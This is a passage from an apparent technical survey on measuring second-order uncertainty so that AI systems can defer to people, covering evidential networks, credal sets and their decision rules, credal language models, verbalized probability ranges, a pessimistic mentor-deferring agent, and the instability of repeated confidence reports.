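Jürgens and colleagues compared the evidential networks' spread with a standard that doesn't depend on λ. They drew 100 training sets from a known process, trained an ordinary network on each, and recorded how much the predictions varied. The spread differed substantially from this variation, most of all where there were no training data. Changing λ over several orders of magnitude barely changed the mismatch. They describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples as a whole.

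The 2022 paper by Bengs and colleagues is weaker evidence on this point. In its simulation of a fair coin with λ at 0.1, the entropy of the best second-order distribution fell from 4.9 bits after 1,000 tosses to 1.6 bits after 100,000, so the spread did shrink with more data. But the reported values depend almost entirely on λ divided by the number of tosses, as they would if the penalty were counted once for the whole data set. The paper defines a loss in which each toss carries its own penalty, and under that loss the spread should settle at a fixed width. Shen and colleagues also point out that the paper's proofs wrongly treat the differential entropy of a single point as zero, when it is minus infinity. The theorem by Shen and colleagues doesn't rely on those proofs.

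### Vacuity as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

Vacuity can be used for deferral even if its absolute values are wrong, as long as it is higher on the cases that need help. An operator can then find a suitable threshold by testing. Jürgens and colleagues concede that ranking inputs by uncertainty is enough for tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, and they think this explains why evidential networks often do well at them.

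Shen and colleagues argue that these networks are really detectors of unfamiliar inputs. An existing detection method trains an ordinary classifier so that the sum of its exponentiated scores is large on familiar inputs and small on unfamiliar ones. An evidential network's total concentration plays the same role as that sum. In their tests on small photographs, detection generally improved as λ got smaller. A smaller λ raises the target total for familiar inputs, which widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar ones.

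However, training a network only on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee that it will predict low evidence for unfamiliar ones. Prior networks, which Malinin and Gales proposed in 2018, are trained on unfamiliar examples too, with a loss that rewards a flat Dirichlet distribution on them. The developers then have to guess what kinds of unfamiliar input the system will meet.

Posterior networks, from Charpentier and colleagues in 2020, calculate the evidence from how closely the training examples cluster around an input:

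evidence for class k = (training examples of class k) × (estimated density of class k at the input)

If a class has 5,000 examples and its estimated density at the input is 0.002, the evidence is 10. Far from the training data, the density approaches zero, so vacuity returns to 1. If the density estimate is good, vacuity therefore reflects how little training data lies near the input, which the loss alone doesn't ensure. Shen and colleagues found that density models could perform poorly even with a moderate number of features, and that prior networks were sensitive to architecture. On real images, neither approach had a clear advantage over simpler evidential networks.

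Some researchers accept the theoretical objections to evidential learning but still use it. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses it to estimate items' relevance from users' clicks, and defends it as a heuristic that gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty. The method relies on a penalty and on stopping training early to keep the spread from collapsing. The defence is fair for ranking, but the spread then depends partly on when training stopped, so a vacuity threshold chosen for one network may not suit the next version.

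Even an accurate spread is of limited use for predicting errors. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among all cases that receive the same second-order distribution, the outcome occurs as often as the mean predicts. He proves that the spread of such a model contains no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives. As with cases A and B, the outcome would occur equally often in the folders for outputs (4, 1) and (80, 20). So if vacuity helps predict errors among cases with the same expected probability, those probabilities must be miscalibrated, and correcting them might help as much.

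Hoarau presents his criterion as a test of whether epistemic uncertainty can be trusted, but it checks only the means. A network that swapped (4, 1) and (80, 20) on every folder would still pass, even though its vacuity would be high where it should be low, and vice versa.

### Learning the spread from other models

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to the use of a single trained network, which leaves out the uncertainty about which network the data would have produced. They propose training several ordinary models on random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Those predictions provide the sample of class probabilities that ordinary labels can't. The system still needs only one pass in use, but developers have to train all the models beforehand.

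With this method, epistemic uncertainty did fall as the data grew. On two collections of small photographs, networks trained to imitate several models also detected misclassified images better than most of the standard evidential networks, especially on the collection with 100 classes. But Shen and colleagues detected those errors using total uncertainty, a first-order measure, so the result supports learning from several models more than deferring when vacuity is high. The evidential network also inherits any error that all the models share.

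*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) instead bases the loss on possibility theory, which grades how plausible each hypothesis is without requiring the grades to add up to 1. The loss has a simple formula and takes about ten lines of code, and the method was competitive with other leading ones on a range of benchmarks. Although the theoretical basis is firmer, the code still adds a penalty on the parameters of wrong classes, with a weight that the developer chooses, and this is the setting that caused the trouble in earlier versions.

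### Credal and interval evidential classification

Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, combine evidential networks with credal sets. Their credal method trains several posterior networks and takes only the expected class probabilities from each. The credal set contains these predictions and all mixtures of them. The second-order uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks, so the method no longer uses vacuity directly.

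When the system answers, it returns the smallest set of labels that has a probability of at least 95 percent according to every network. It abstains when total uncertainty, defined here as the highest entropy of any distribution in the credal set, is too high. Finding that entropy exactly can require numerical optimisation, so Caprio and colleagues also provide quick bounds. Let L be the highest entropy among the M networks' own predictions. The true maximum is at least L and at most L + log₂ M, and it can't exceed log₂ K, the entropy when all K classes are equally likely. For a threshold τ, the rule is as follows:

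1. If the upper bound is at or below τ, return a set of labels.
2. If L is above τ, abstain because total uncertainty is certainly too high.
3. If τ lies between the bounds, abstain because they are inconclusive.

The test used three networks and the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST collection. Caprio and colleagues set τ at 90 percent of the maximum entropy, or 2.99 bits. Since log₂ 3 is 1.58, the quick rule abstains whenever any one network's entropy is above 1.40 bits. This criterion is first-order, and disagreement among the networks doesn't affect it. If each network were certain of a different digit, L would be zero and the system would answer with a set of all three digits.

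When it answered for all 10,000 test images, the system classified 98.11 percent correctly. Its sets contained 1.34 digits on average and included the right one for 99.82 percent of the images, well above the 95 percent target. With the quick rule, the system accepted 95.60 percent of the images, and its error rate on those was about 0.79 percent, down from 1.89 percent on the full set. It declined about 440 images and would have misclassified roughly 113 of them.

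When numerical optimisation replaced the bounds, coverage rose to 99.96 percent, so the system declined only about four images. In nearly all the abstentions under the quick rule, therefore, the bounds were inconclusive but the true total uncertainty was acceptable. The loose bounds made the system more cautious, which removed more than half of the errors. A lower threshold with the exact calculation might have done as well or better, and an operator could choose it deliberately.

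The bounds don't work with two possible outcomes, because the upper bound is then always one bit and the system always abstains. For this situation, Caprio and colleagues give an exact formula, which is the entropy of the probability closest to 0.5 within the networks' range. In case A, where every forecast is 0.8, this gives 0.72 bits. In case B, the range from 0.10 to 0.99 includes 0.5, so the result is one bit. With a threshold of 0.9 bits, the system would decide case A and defer case B.

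The interval method needs only one network after training. It forms a credal set by letting the relative weight of each class rise by up to a fixed factor. Caprio and colleagues choose the factor by comparing the single network with the three-network system on separate images, and limiting how far the single network underestimates the larger system's worst-case expected loss. Like a penalty weight, the factor sets the amount of uncertainty from outside the network, but it is chosen to meet a stated target. The method kept 96.36 percent of the images and reduced the error rate from 2.73 to 1.39 percent.

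Neither method ranked errors better than ordinary disagreement. The gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the credal set detected misclassified digits with an AUROC of 0.947. The standard disagreement score for the same three networks reached 0.961, and an ensemble of three ordinary classifiers reached 0.957. A single posterior network, scored by the mutual information of its Dirichlet distribution, reached 0.926. These are all second-order scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether any of them beats entropy.

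Caprio and colleagues also added random noise to the images. The credal system's accuracy fell to 47.92 percent, while a Bayesian system with three networks of similar size stayed at 90.30 percent. The credal system's uncertainty scores still distinguished noisy images from clean ones well, so it could have passed the noisy ones to a person, but it would then have deferred many images that the Bayesian system could classify correctly.

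## Credal sets and deciding from a range of probabilities

Mutual information, member variance and expected regret all need weights on the forecasts, and in case B a modest change in the weights changes the decision. A credal set is a set of distributions that are all considered plausible, with no weights attached. It usually also includes their mixtures. An outcome's lower probability is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest.

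In case B, the forecasts for "safe" are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.10, so its lower probability is 0.10 and its upper probability is 0.99. The range for "harmful" is 0.01 to 0.90. In case A, the range for "safe" is the single point 0.8, and in case C it runs from 0.6 to 1.0. The ranges distinguish three cases that have the same average, but an agent that doesn't average the forecasts can't use Chow's rule and needs another way to decide.

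### The case for a range

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against ranges but first explains their appeal. In some cases a single probability is clearly about right. If a biased coin has landed heads on 83 percent of thousands of tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is about 83 percent. The probability that an even number of humans were born in 1984 is about 50 percent, although few people have any evidence about it. But if a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and a range such as 10 to 80 percent is a natural answer.

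Elga quotes several philosophers who defend this answer. Isaac Levi held that a precise judgment can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence, and Peter Walley considered lack of evidence the most important source of imprecision. On their view, the range reflects the evidence rather than the reasoner's limits, so a much faster computer with the same evidence about the bag should still give a range.

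Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about machine learning in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*. The chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1/52 only if the pack is complete and standard, and an unknown pack could have missing or duplicate cards. They argue that a single distribution can't express this ignorance, that Bayesians have to choose a prior even without data, and that averaging over models hides their disagreements.

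The complaint about averaging is not a reason to give up weights, because a posterior does record ignorance until someone averages it. The complaint about priors is more serious. Suppose an agent knows nothing about the chance that a deletion does harm and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then gives a 50 percent probability to the chance being below 0.5. If it instead treats every value as equally likely for the chance that two independent deletions both do harm, which is the square of the original chance, it gives only 25 percent. Both priors are attempts to express complete ignorance, yet they disagree, while a credal set can include both. (Manchingal and colleagues name Jeffreys' prior as an example of this problem, but that prior is designed to avoid it.)

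### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that no acceptable rule turns a range of probabilities into a decision. Suppose an agent's probability of rain runs from 10 to 80 percent, and someone offers it two bets in quick succession. The dry bet wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. The rain bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. The agent knows that both offers are coming and that it will learn nothing in between. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so rejecting both is a mistake.

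If the probability of rain is p, the expected gain is 15 − 25p for the dry bet and 25p − 10 for the rain bet. Over the agent's range of probabilities, the expected gain runs from $12.50 to −$5 for the dry bet and from −$7.50 to $10 for the rain bet. A rule that permits any choice favoured by some plausible probability therefore lets the agent reject both bets. A worst-case rule applied to each bet separately makes it reject both. An agent with a single probability would never reject both, because the dry bet is favourable whenever p is below 0.6 and the rain bet whenever p is above 0.4.

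The agent could act on the midpoint of its range, 45 percent, and accept both bets. Elga replies that the range then has no purpose, since the evidence was supposed to be too thin to justify an exact betting price. He concludes that a perfectly rational agent has one precise probability, although the evidence may permit more than one. In case B, the agent could then give the fifth forecast any reasonable weight, but it would have to choose one.

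Levi had already accepted that his own rule allows an agent to reject both bets. Others dispute Elga's argument. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that its assumptions are too strong and that an agent with a range of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the worst-case rule. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, avoids the conclusion by treating an imprecise probability as a case of vagueness. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* argues that sharp probabilities also have serious difficulties in representing agnosticism.

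In this example, a worst-case agent can avoid the problem by looking one step ahead. If it has accepted the dry bet, adding the rain bet replaces a possible expected loss of $5 with a certain gain of $5, so it will accept. If it has rejected the dry bet, it will reject the rain bet too and gain nothing. Knowing this, it accepts the dry bet. An agent misses the $5 gain only if it judges each decision in isolation, as most deferral rules do. A trading system could refer two purchases to a person because each looks too risky alone, even though together they carry no risk.

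Elga's conclusion is also limited to perfectly rational agents. He acknowledges that his argument doesn't count against some worst-case theories if they are read as advice for imperfect agents. Five trained networks are far from perfectly rational, so it is more useful to ask whether deciding from ranges leads to lower losses than deciding from weights that nobody can justify.

### Four decision rules

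Suppose again that the agent can delete the folder, keep it or ask a reviewer. Either mistake has a loss of 1, and asking has a fixed loss of 0.25. If h is the chance that deletion does harm, deleting has an expected loss of h and keeping has an expected loss of 1 − h. In case B, h runs from 0.01 to 0.90. The expected loss of deleting is therefore between 0.01 and 0.90, and that of keeping is between 0.10 and 0.99. There are four standard rules for choosing:

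- **Interval dominance** removes an action if its lowest expected loss is above the highest expected loss of some other action.
- **Maximality** removes an action if some other action has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set.
- **E-admissibility** keeps an action only if it is the best one under at least one distribution in the set.
- **Worst-case choice** takes the action whose highest expected loss is smallest.

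| Rule | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule, using the average | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| Interval dominance | Delete | Delete, keep or ask | Delete or ask |
| Maximality | Delete | Delete, keep or ask | Delete or ask |
| E-admissibility, mixtures included | Delete | Delete, keep or ask | Delete or ask |
| E-admissibility, the five forecasts only | Delete | Delete or keep | Delete or ask |
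| Worst-case choice | Delete | Ask | Ask |

Only worst-case choice selects asking in case B. The other credal rules leave a shortlist of actions, so engineers who use them for deferral also have to specify that the system defers whenever more than one action remains.

Without mixtures, E-admissibility rules out asking in case B. Deleting is best under four of the forecasts and keeping is best under the fifth, and none is uncertain enough to make asking best. But asking is the only action that avoids a large expected loss under all five. Including the mixtures makes asking admissible, because some of them put h between 0.25 and 0.75, where asking is best.

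Interval dominance and maximality agree here but can differ if actions have related losses. Suppose the agent can also make a partial backup first, which halves the expected loss from deletion to 0.5h, between 0.005 and 0.45. Maximality rules out plain deletion because the backup is better under every forecast. Interval dominance keeps plain deletion because the two ranges overlap. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) describe interval dominance as the most conservative of the standard rules. Its practical advantage is that it needs only the two ends of each range.

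A system that only has to name an answer can apply interval dominance directly to the answers' probabilities. It commits if one answer's lower probability is above every other answer's upper probability. In case C, "safe" has a lower probability of 0.6 and "harmful" an upper probability of 0.4, so the system commits to "safe". Worst-case choice defers in the same case because it takes into account the loss from deferring. When that loss is 0.25, it requires a lower probability of at least 0.75 to commit.

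### Outliers and extra members

One unusual member can force a credal system to defer. If 99 members give "safe" a probability of 0.97 and one gives it 0.10, the range is almost as wide as in case B, and the system defers to the reviewer under the worst-case rule. With equal weights, even a helper who knew which forecast was right would reduce the expected loss by only 0.008, far less than the 0.25 that asking adds. Deferring is right if the unusual forecast reflects something real, but the system also defers if that member's training went wrong.

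Adding members makes this more likely. A new forecast can widen a range but never narrow it, so adding a model never shortens the list of answers that survive interval dominance, as Manchingal and colleagues prove. Suppose each member independently has a 5 percent chance of preferring the wrong action in a case that the others find easy. The chance that at least one member does so is 23 percent with five members and 64 percent with twenty. The system defers more often even though the members are no less informed than before. Mutual information, by contrast, would stabilize as members were added.

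Developers can discard the most extreme forecasts or the least credible models, but deciding how many to discard reintroduces a judgment about how much each model counts.

### Measures of the width of a credal set

Several measures turn a credal set into a single score without using weights. One is the entropy difference, which is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest.

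The generalised Hartley measure is a sum over all sets of outcomes. Each set contributes the part of its lower probability that its smaller subsets don't account for, multiplied by log₂ of the number of outcomes in the set. In case B, "safe" alone accounts for 0.10 and "harmful" alone for 0.01, which leaves 0.89 for the pair. Since log₂ 2 is 1, the measure is 0.89.

Maximum mean imprecision, in the version used by Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event, where an event can combine several outcomes. With many outcomes there are too many events to check, but a simple bound exists:

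maximum mean imprecision ≤ 1 − Σ (lower probability of each outcome)

The upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen. The gap between the event's upper and lower probabilities is therefore 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of the event and its opposite. Each of these two lower probabilities is at least the sum of the lower probabilities of the individual outcomes involved, so the gap is at most 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of all possible outcomes.

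| Range for "safe" | Entropy difference (bits) | Generalised Hartley (bits) | Maximum mean imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case B: 0.10 to 0.99 | 0.919 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| Case C: 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.971 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Case C lowered by 0.3: 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.119 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

With two outcomes, the generalised Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision both equal the width of the range. The entropy difference also depends on where the range lies. It is larger for case C than for case B, although C's range is less than half as wide, and it falls by almost nine tenths when the same range moves to the middle of the scale, where entropy hardly changes.

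The width of the range isn't enough to determine whether to defer. A range of 0.45 to 0.55 is narrow but doesn't settle whether to delete, while every probability in the much wider range of 0.6 to 1.0 favours deletion if the only alternative is to keep the folder.

### Credal Large Language Models

Manchingal and colleagues applied interval dominance to language models. They trained five adapters for each of three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5). An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the base model stays fixed. The adapters differed in their size, their learning rate, the parts of the network they changed and the sample of data used to train them. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest probabilities that the five adapters give it.

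For multiple-choice questions, the system compares the probabilities of the first token (the unit of text that a language model produces at each step), which is the whole answer. For free-form answers, this comparison can mislead. In one example, about what families make for the festival of Diwali, the adapters' probabilities for beginning with "special" rather than "Special" ranged from 0.029 to 0.938, so the system did not commit to a first token.

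The system therefore also works with complete answers. It generates several, uses every adapter to determine which ones mean the same thing, and adds up the probabilities of the answers that share each meaning. In the Diwali example, all the answers had the same meaning, with a lower probability of 0.776, and the system correctly committed to it. Each adapter also assigns some probability to answers the system didn't generate. The system adds this unexplored probability to the upper probability of every meaning, and doesn't commit if the unexplored probability is larger than the best meaning's lower probability.

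On two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, the system committed to an answer on 73 to 91 percent of questions and was right on 90.5 to 98.4 percent of those (the paper's abstract gives 89 to 98 percent). Manchingal and colleagues compared it with a baseline that averaged the same five adapters, ranked the questions by total entropy and answered the same number. Across the six combinations of model and question set, the credal rule was more accurate than the baseline in four, equal in one and slightly worse in one. Its largest advantage was 1.7 percentage points, or about six questions.

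Free-form questions led to far more deferral. On CoQA, which has questions about a passage, and on TriviaQA without a passage, the system committed on 24 to 48 percent of questions and was right on 91 to 96 percent of those. On TriviaQA with a passage, it committed on only 1 to 6 percent, although its best answer was right on 76 to 86 percent of all questions. The adapters formatted their answers differently, so most of the probability went to answers that the system never wrote out, and hardly any of this deferral reflected doubt about the facts.

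Manchingal and colleagues emphasize that the rule has no threshold to tune. In practice, it behaves like a threshold of 0.5 on the lower probability. An answer whose lower probability is above 0.5 always beats its rivals, since no adapter has as much as 0.5 left for them. On 2,250 free-form prompts, the rule differed from this simple threshold on only nine. The threshold is the worst-case choice if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. If a wrong answer loses κ times as much, and abstaining gains nothing, the worst-case rule is to commit when

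lower probability ≥ κ / (1 + κ)

On CoQA with Llama, a κ of 0.5 gave 54 percent coverage at 93 percent accuracy, and a κ of 4 gave 16 percent coverage with no errors. An operator who knows the consequences of wrong answers and deferrals should therefore choose κ.

A system can also rank questions by their lower probability. The table gives accuracy at 80 percent coverage, first for that ranking and then for the better of the rankings by total entropy and mutual information from the same adapters.

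| Questions | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 84.5 / 84.0 | 85.0 / 84.5 | 82.5 / 79.0 |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 92.0 / 94.0 | 91.5 / 92.0 | 86.0 / 90.5 |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 86.5 / 85.0 | 84.5 / 83.5 | 62.0 / 66.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 98.0 / 96.8 | 99.8 / 99.5 | 98.0 / 97.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.0 / 85.3 | 95.3 / 95.0 | 93.8 / 94.0 |

The credal score won ten of the fifteen comparisons, often by very little. On CoQA and TriviaQA, a difference of half a percentage point amounts to a single question. The comparison on those two sets is also uneven, because the averaged scores used only the first token while the credal score used the meanings of complete answers. A fair baseline would average the adapters' probabilities for each meaning. Only the multiple-choice results isolate the effect of replacing an average with a range, and the gain there exceeded 1.5 points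 in only one of six comparisons.

Other baselines used a single model, including semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. On CoQA, the credal system was 5 to 7 points more accurate at 80 percent coverage than the best single-model method. As with the ensembles in earlier sections, much of this advantage may come simply from having several models.

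### When the evidence is wrong

To test whether the system detects bad evidence, Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passage that contained the answer. On CoQA, the system then committed to an answer on 4–8 percent of questions, down from 31–48 percent, and only 22–33 percent of those answers were correct. Entropy thresholds set to give the same coverage on normal passages let through up to 8 percent of the corrupted prompts for the averaged adapters and up to 16 percent for a single model.

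On OpenBookQA, corrupting the supporting fact lowered the models' commitment rate from 87–92 percent to 65–71 percent. Accuracy on the committed answers stayed between 89 and 96 percent, so the models could often answer correctly without that fact, and committing was reasonable.

The credal score was the best detector of corrupted inputs on all five data sets with Gemma. On TriviaQA with a passage, its AUROC was 0.882, compared with 0.723 for mutual information. It was not always best with the other models. With Llama, it ranked fourth on the same questions, behind semantic entropy and two Bayesian methods. With Qwen, it was second to the averaged adapters' entropy on CoQA (0.793 against 0.797) and to their mutual information on TriviaQA (0.791 against 0.836). Manchingal and colleagues attribute most of the ability to rank corrupted inputs to the ensemble, and regard the decision rule as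 the credal set's contribution.

The ranges were also too high in some cases. The researchers grouped the multiple-choice questions by the midpoint of the chosen answer's range and checked whether each group's accuracy fell inside its average range. It did in 24 of 30 groups and fell below the range in the other six. Five of those six were on ARC-Challenge, which the adapters were not trained on. All five adapters also share a base model, so they share any mistakes it learned.

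Agreement among the adapters also doesn't show that a request is safe. With Gemma, the system committed on 97 percent of harmful prompts and 38 percent of harmless ones, because all five adapters tended to refuse with confidence. A high lower probability here meant only that the adapters agreed on what to do.

### Asking a language model for a range

Training adapters requires access to a model's weights. Yang and colleagues instead prompt the model for a lower and an upper probability for each possible answer. The prompt defines these as the smallest plausible probability and the largest defensible one. A program repeats the request until the lower probabilities sum to no more than 1.

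The uncertainty score, the bound on maximum mean imprecision, is 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities. The upper probabilities don't affect it. If a model assigns four answers lower probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the score is 0.40. If it assigns two answers lower probabilities of 0.50 each, the score is zero, which indicates no uncertainty about the probabilities, although the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss.

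Yang and colleagues first tested the method on a puzzle in which GPT-5-mini had to infer from examples a rule for changing the letters of a word. They made some output letters lower-case at random and ignored capitalisation when marking the answers. The score from the ranges separated chance from ignorance, as a second-order signal should. It stayed almost flat as randomness increased, while the uncertainty implied by an ordinary confidence statement rose. More examples reduced both the error rate and the range score, but the ordinary statement stayed uncertain.

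The ordinary statement was not necessarily wrong, though. If each letter has a 25 percent chance of being lower-case, even the most likely spelling of a four-letter word has a probability of only 0.32. A model that took the question to be about the exact spelling should have stayed uncertain no matter how many examples it saw.

They then used factual questions with one correct answer and measured how well each score detected errors. Each test had 200 questions and five repetitions. The table gives the AUROC.

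| Model and questions | One stated confidence | Confidence after listing four answers | Stated ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.771 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.771 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.703 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.713 |

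Ranges made almost no difference for GPT-5 but helped consistently for Gemini. Yang and colleagues also formed ranges by asking for a single probability five times and taking the lowest and highest answers. This gave the best results for GPT-5, with AUROCs of 0.880, 0.775 and 0.793. But for Gemini on AmbigQA, the AUROC was only 0.598, well below that of an ordinary confidence statement.

For questions with several acceptable answers, Yang and colleagues asked the model to price a $1 bet on each answer, with prices that add up to $1. The entropy of those prices, a first-order score over the same list of answers, detected ambiguous questions better than their other methods. They did not report how well it detects errors on unambiguous questions, which would be a useful baseline, so part of the gain from ranges may come from making the model consider every answer.

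A stated range is also only text, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully verify whether a model's numbers are rational. An operator would be sensible to check the ranges against actual accuracy before using them to defer, as Manchingal and colleagues did for their adapters.

### The pessimistic agent

Worst-case choice can support a formal safety guarantee if the set of models is rich enough. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that learns from rewards and can hand any action to a mentor, such as a person. It has a countable set of world models, which predict what follows from its actions, and it updates their weights by Bayes' rule. At each step, it does the following:

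1. Take the most probable world models, in order, until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share β, such as 0.95.
2. Find the plan whose expected reward is highest in the worst of these models. This reward is the plan's pessimistic value.
3. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor at random according to their weights, and calculate the reward that the mentor would get in that world.
4. Defer if the mentor's reward exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise, follow the plan.

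The share β limits the influence of outliers. If the first four forecasts in case B had weights of 0.24 each and the fifth had 0.04, an agent with β at 0.95 would ignore the fifth. With β at 0.97, it would include the fifth and treat deletion as 90 percent likely to do harm. The agent uses the weights only to select models, not to average their forecasts.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any event in a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if its designers can't define the event or recognize it when it occurs. The proof uses an imaginary "doomed" model, which makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations before the event therefore can't favor the true model over the doomed one. If the doomed model is among those the agent considers, any plan that causes the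 event has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers.

The doomed model is certain to be included while its weight is above 1 − β, because the other models can't reach β without it. Its weight could fall through misleading observations, but the probability that it ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. If the starting weight is w, it follows that

probability that the agent never causes the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w

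If w is 0.001 and β is 0.95, the formula gives −49, which guarantees nothing. With the same w, a guarantee of 99 percent requires a β of 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long period under the mentor's control could first raise the weight of the true model, and the weight of the doomed model would rise with it.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent's set must contain the true world and a doomed version of it for the event in question, and the event must be simple enough for those models to compute. For the results about performance, the mentor's behaviour must also match one of the agent's models of the mentor. All observed rewards must be above some positive minimum. The agent needs far more computation than any real system has, except with very simple models. The guarantee doesn't cover the mentor's actions.

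Two further results show that, in the long run, the agent's expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's and the probability that it defers approaches zero. Neither result limits how many times it defers before that probability becomes small. Cohen and Hutter say they know of no such finite bounds for agents in environments this general.

The number could be very large, because the agent can't distinguish a dangerous novelty from a harmless one. If it has never opened a spreadsheet, there may be a model in which opening one ends all reward, and nothing it has seen counts against that model. A β close enough to 1 to cover a complicated catastrophe also covers simpler, sillier fears. The theory gives no weight to the mentor's time, so it gives no reason to accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for fewer questions. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism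 did more harm than good.

Practical ensembles usually have the opposite problem. Their members are trained to predict observed data, and nothing in that training leads any of them to predict disaster from an untried action. The three world models that did not account for a slippery floor included no equivalent of the doomed model, so choosing by the worst of their forecasts would not have made the robot more cautious.

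## Confidence that changes when the question is asked again

An operator who can reach a language model only through a commercial service can't train an ensemble of it, but can ask it the same question repeatedly. Suppose an agent asks the model five times how likely it is that deleting a folder is safe. For one folder, the answer is 0.8 every time. For another, the answers are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7. Both sets average 0.8, but their spreads are 0 and 0.13, so a rule based on spread would defer on the second folder before the first.

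Instability is how much a model's confidence in one fixed answer varies when something irrelevant changes, such as the run, the wording, the format of the reply or the surrounding text. Its formula is the same as for member variance, but compares requests to one model instead of different models. Instability can also be given as the standard deviation, which is the square root of this variance.

### What counts as instability

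Confidence is unstable when it changes between runs of the same question without new information. It can move from 0.9 to 0.6 while the answer stays "safe", so instability is different from a change of answer, such as "safe" on one run and "harmful" on the next. A model can also be stable but badly calibrated, for example if it always reports 0.99 and is right 70 percent of the time. A change caused by new information is not instability. If someone tells the model that the folder holds the only copy of a tax record, its confidence in "safe" should fall.

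*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) builds this last distinction into a definition, under which rewording should leave the probability of a state of the world unchanged and new evidence should change it. In the paper's example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After an equivalent rewording of the prompt, the figures are 0.20 and 0.40. The probability of each phrase changes, but both phrases mean that the patient is an urgent case, and their combined probability is 0.60 both times. Measuring the spread of token-based confidence therefore requires first adding it up over phrases with the same meaning.

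If a model's stated confidence varies widely when a question is asked again, that can be a sign that its judgement rests on little evidence. A person who is guessing may say 60 percent one day and 90 the next, whereas someone with good grounds for 80 percent should stay close to that figure however the question is worded. But ordinary training doesn't ensure that a wide spread reflects a lack of evidence, and the same is true of vacuity in evidential networks.

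Variation in confidence across repeats of an identical prompt is especially weak evidence of uncertainty about uncertainty. The model assigns a probability to every number it could print, and each run draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the operator sets the temperature (the amount of randomness in the draw) to zero, most of the variation disappears, although the model has no more information than before.

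### Subtracting the noise

To separate the effect of wording from the randomness of the draw, an operator needs several runs of each wording. Suppose every reported confidence is the sum of a typical value, a shift due to the wording and random noise. Averaging R runs of one wording leaves its shift intact and divides the variance of the noise by R. So

variance due to wording = variance of the wordings' averages − (variance between runs of one wording) / R

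Suppose we ask a question in ten wordings, four times each. If the average confidence for each wording has a standard deviation of 0.06 across wordings, and runs of the same wording have a standard deviation of 0.10, the variance due to wording is 0.06² − 0.10²/4 = 0.0011, a standard deviation of about 0.03. With only one run per wording, the expected standard deviation across wordings would be about 0.105, and nine tenths of the variance would be noise. The estimate of variance due to wording is rough for a single question and can even be negative.

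A wording may lower the model's confidence by the same amount on every question. Because this shift isn't evidence about any particular question, the operator should subtract each wording's average confidence over all questions before comparing wordings. Rounding is harder to remove, and it can exaggerate small differences or hide larger ones. If a model reports only multiples of 0.1, underlying values of 0.84 and 0.86 become 0.8 and 0.9, while 0.76 and 0.84 both become 0.8.

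The amount of noise depends on the model. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models predict the survey answers of 340 people, ten times each. On a question about vaccine safety, the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variance that reflects lasting differences between respondents, was 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini. The same raw spread would therefore mean different things in the two models.

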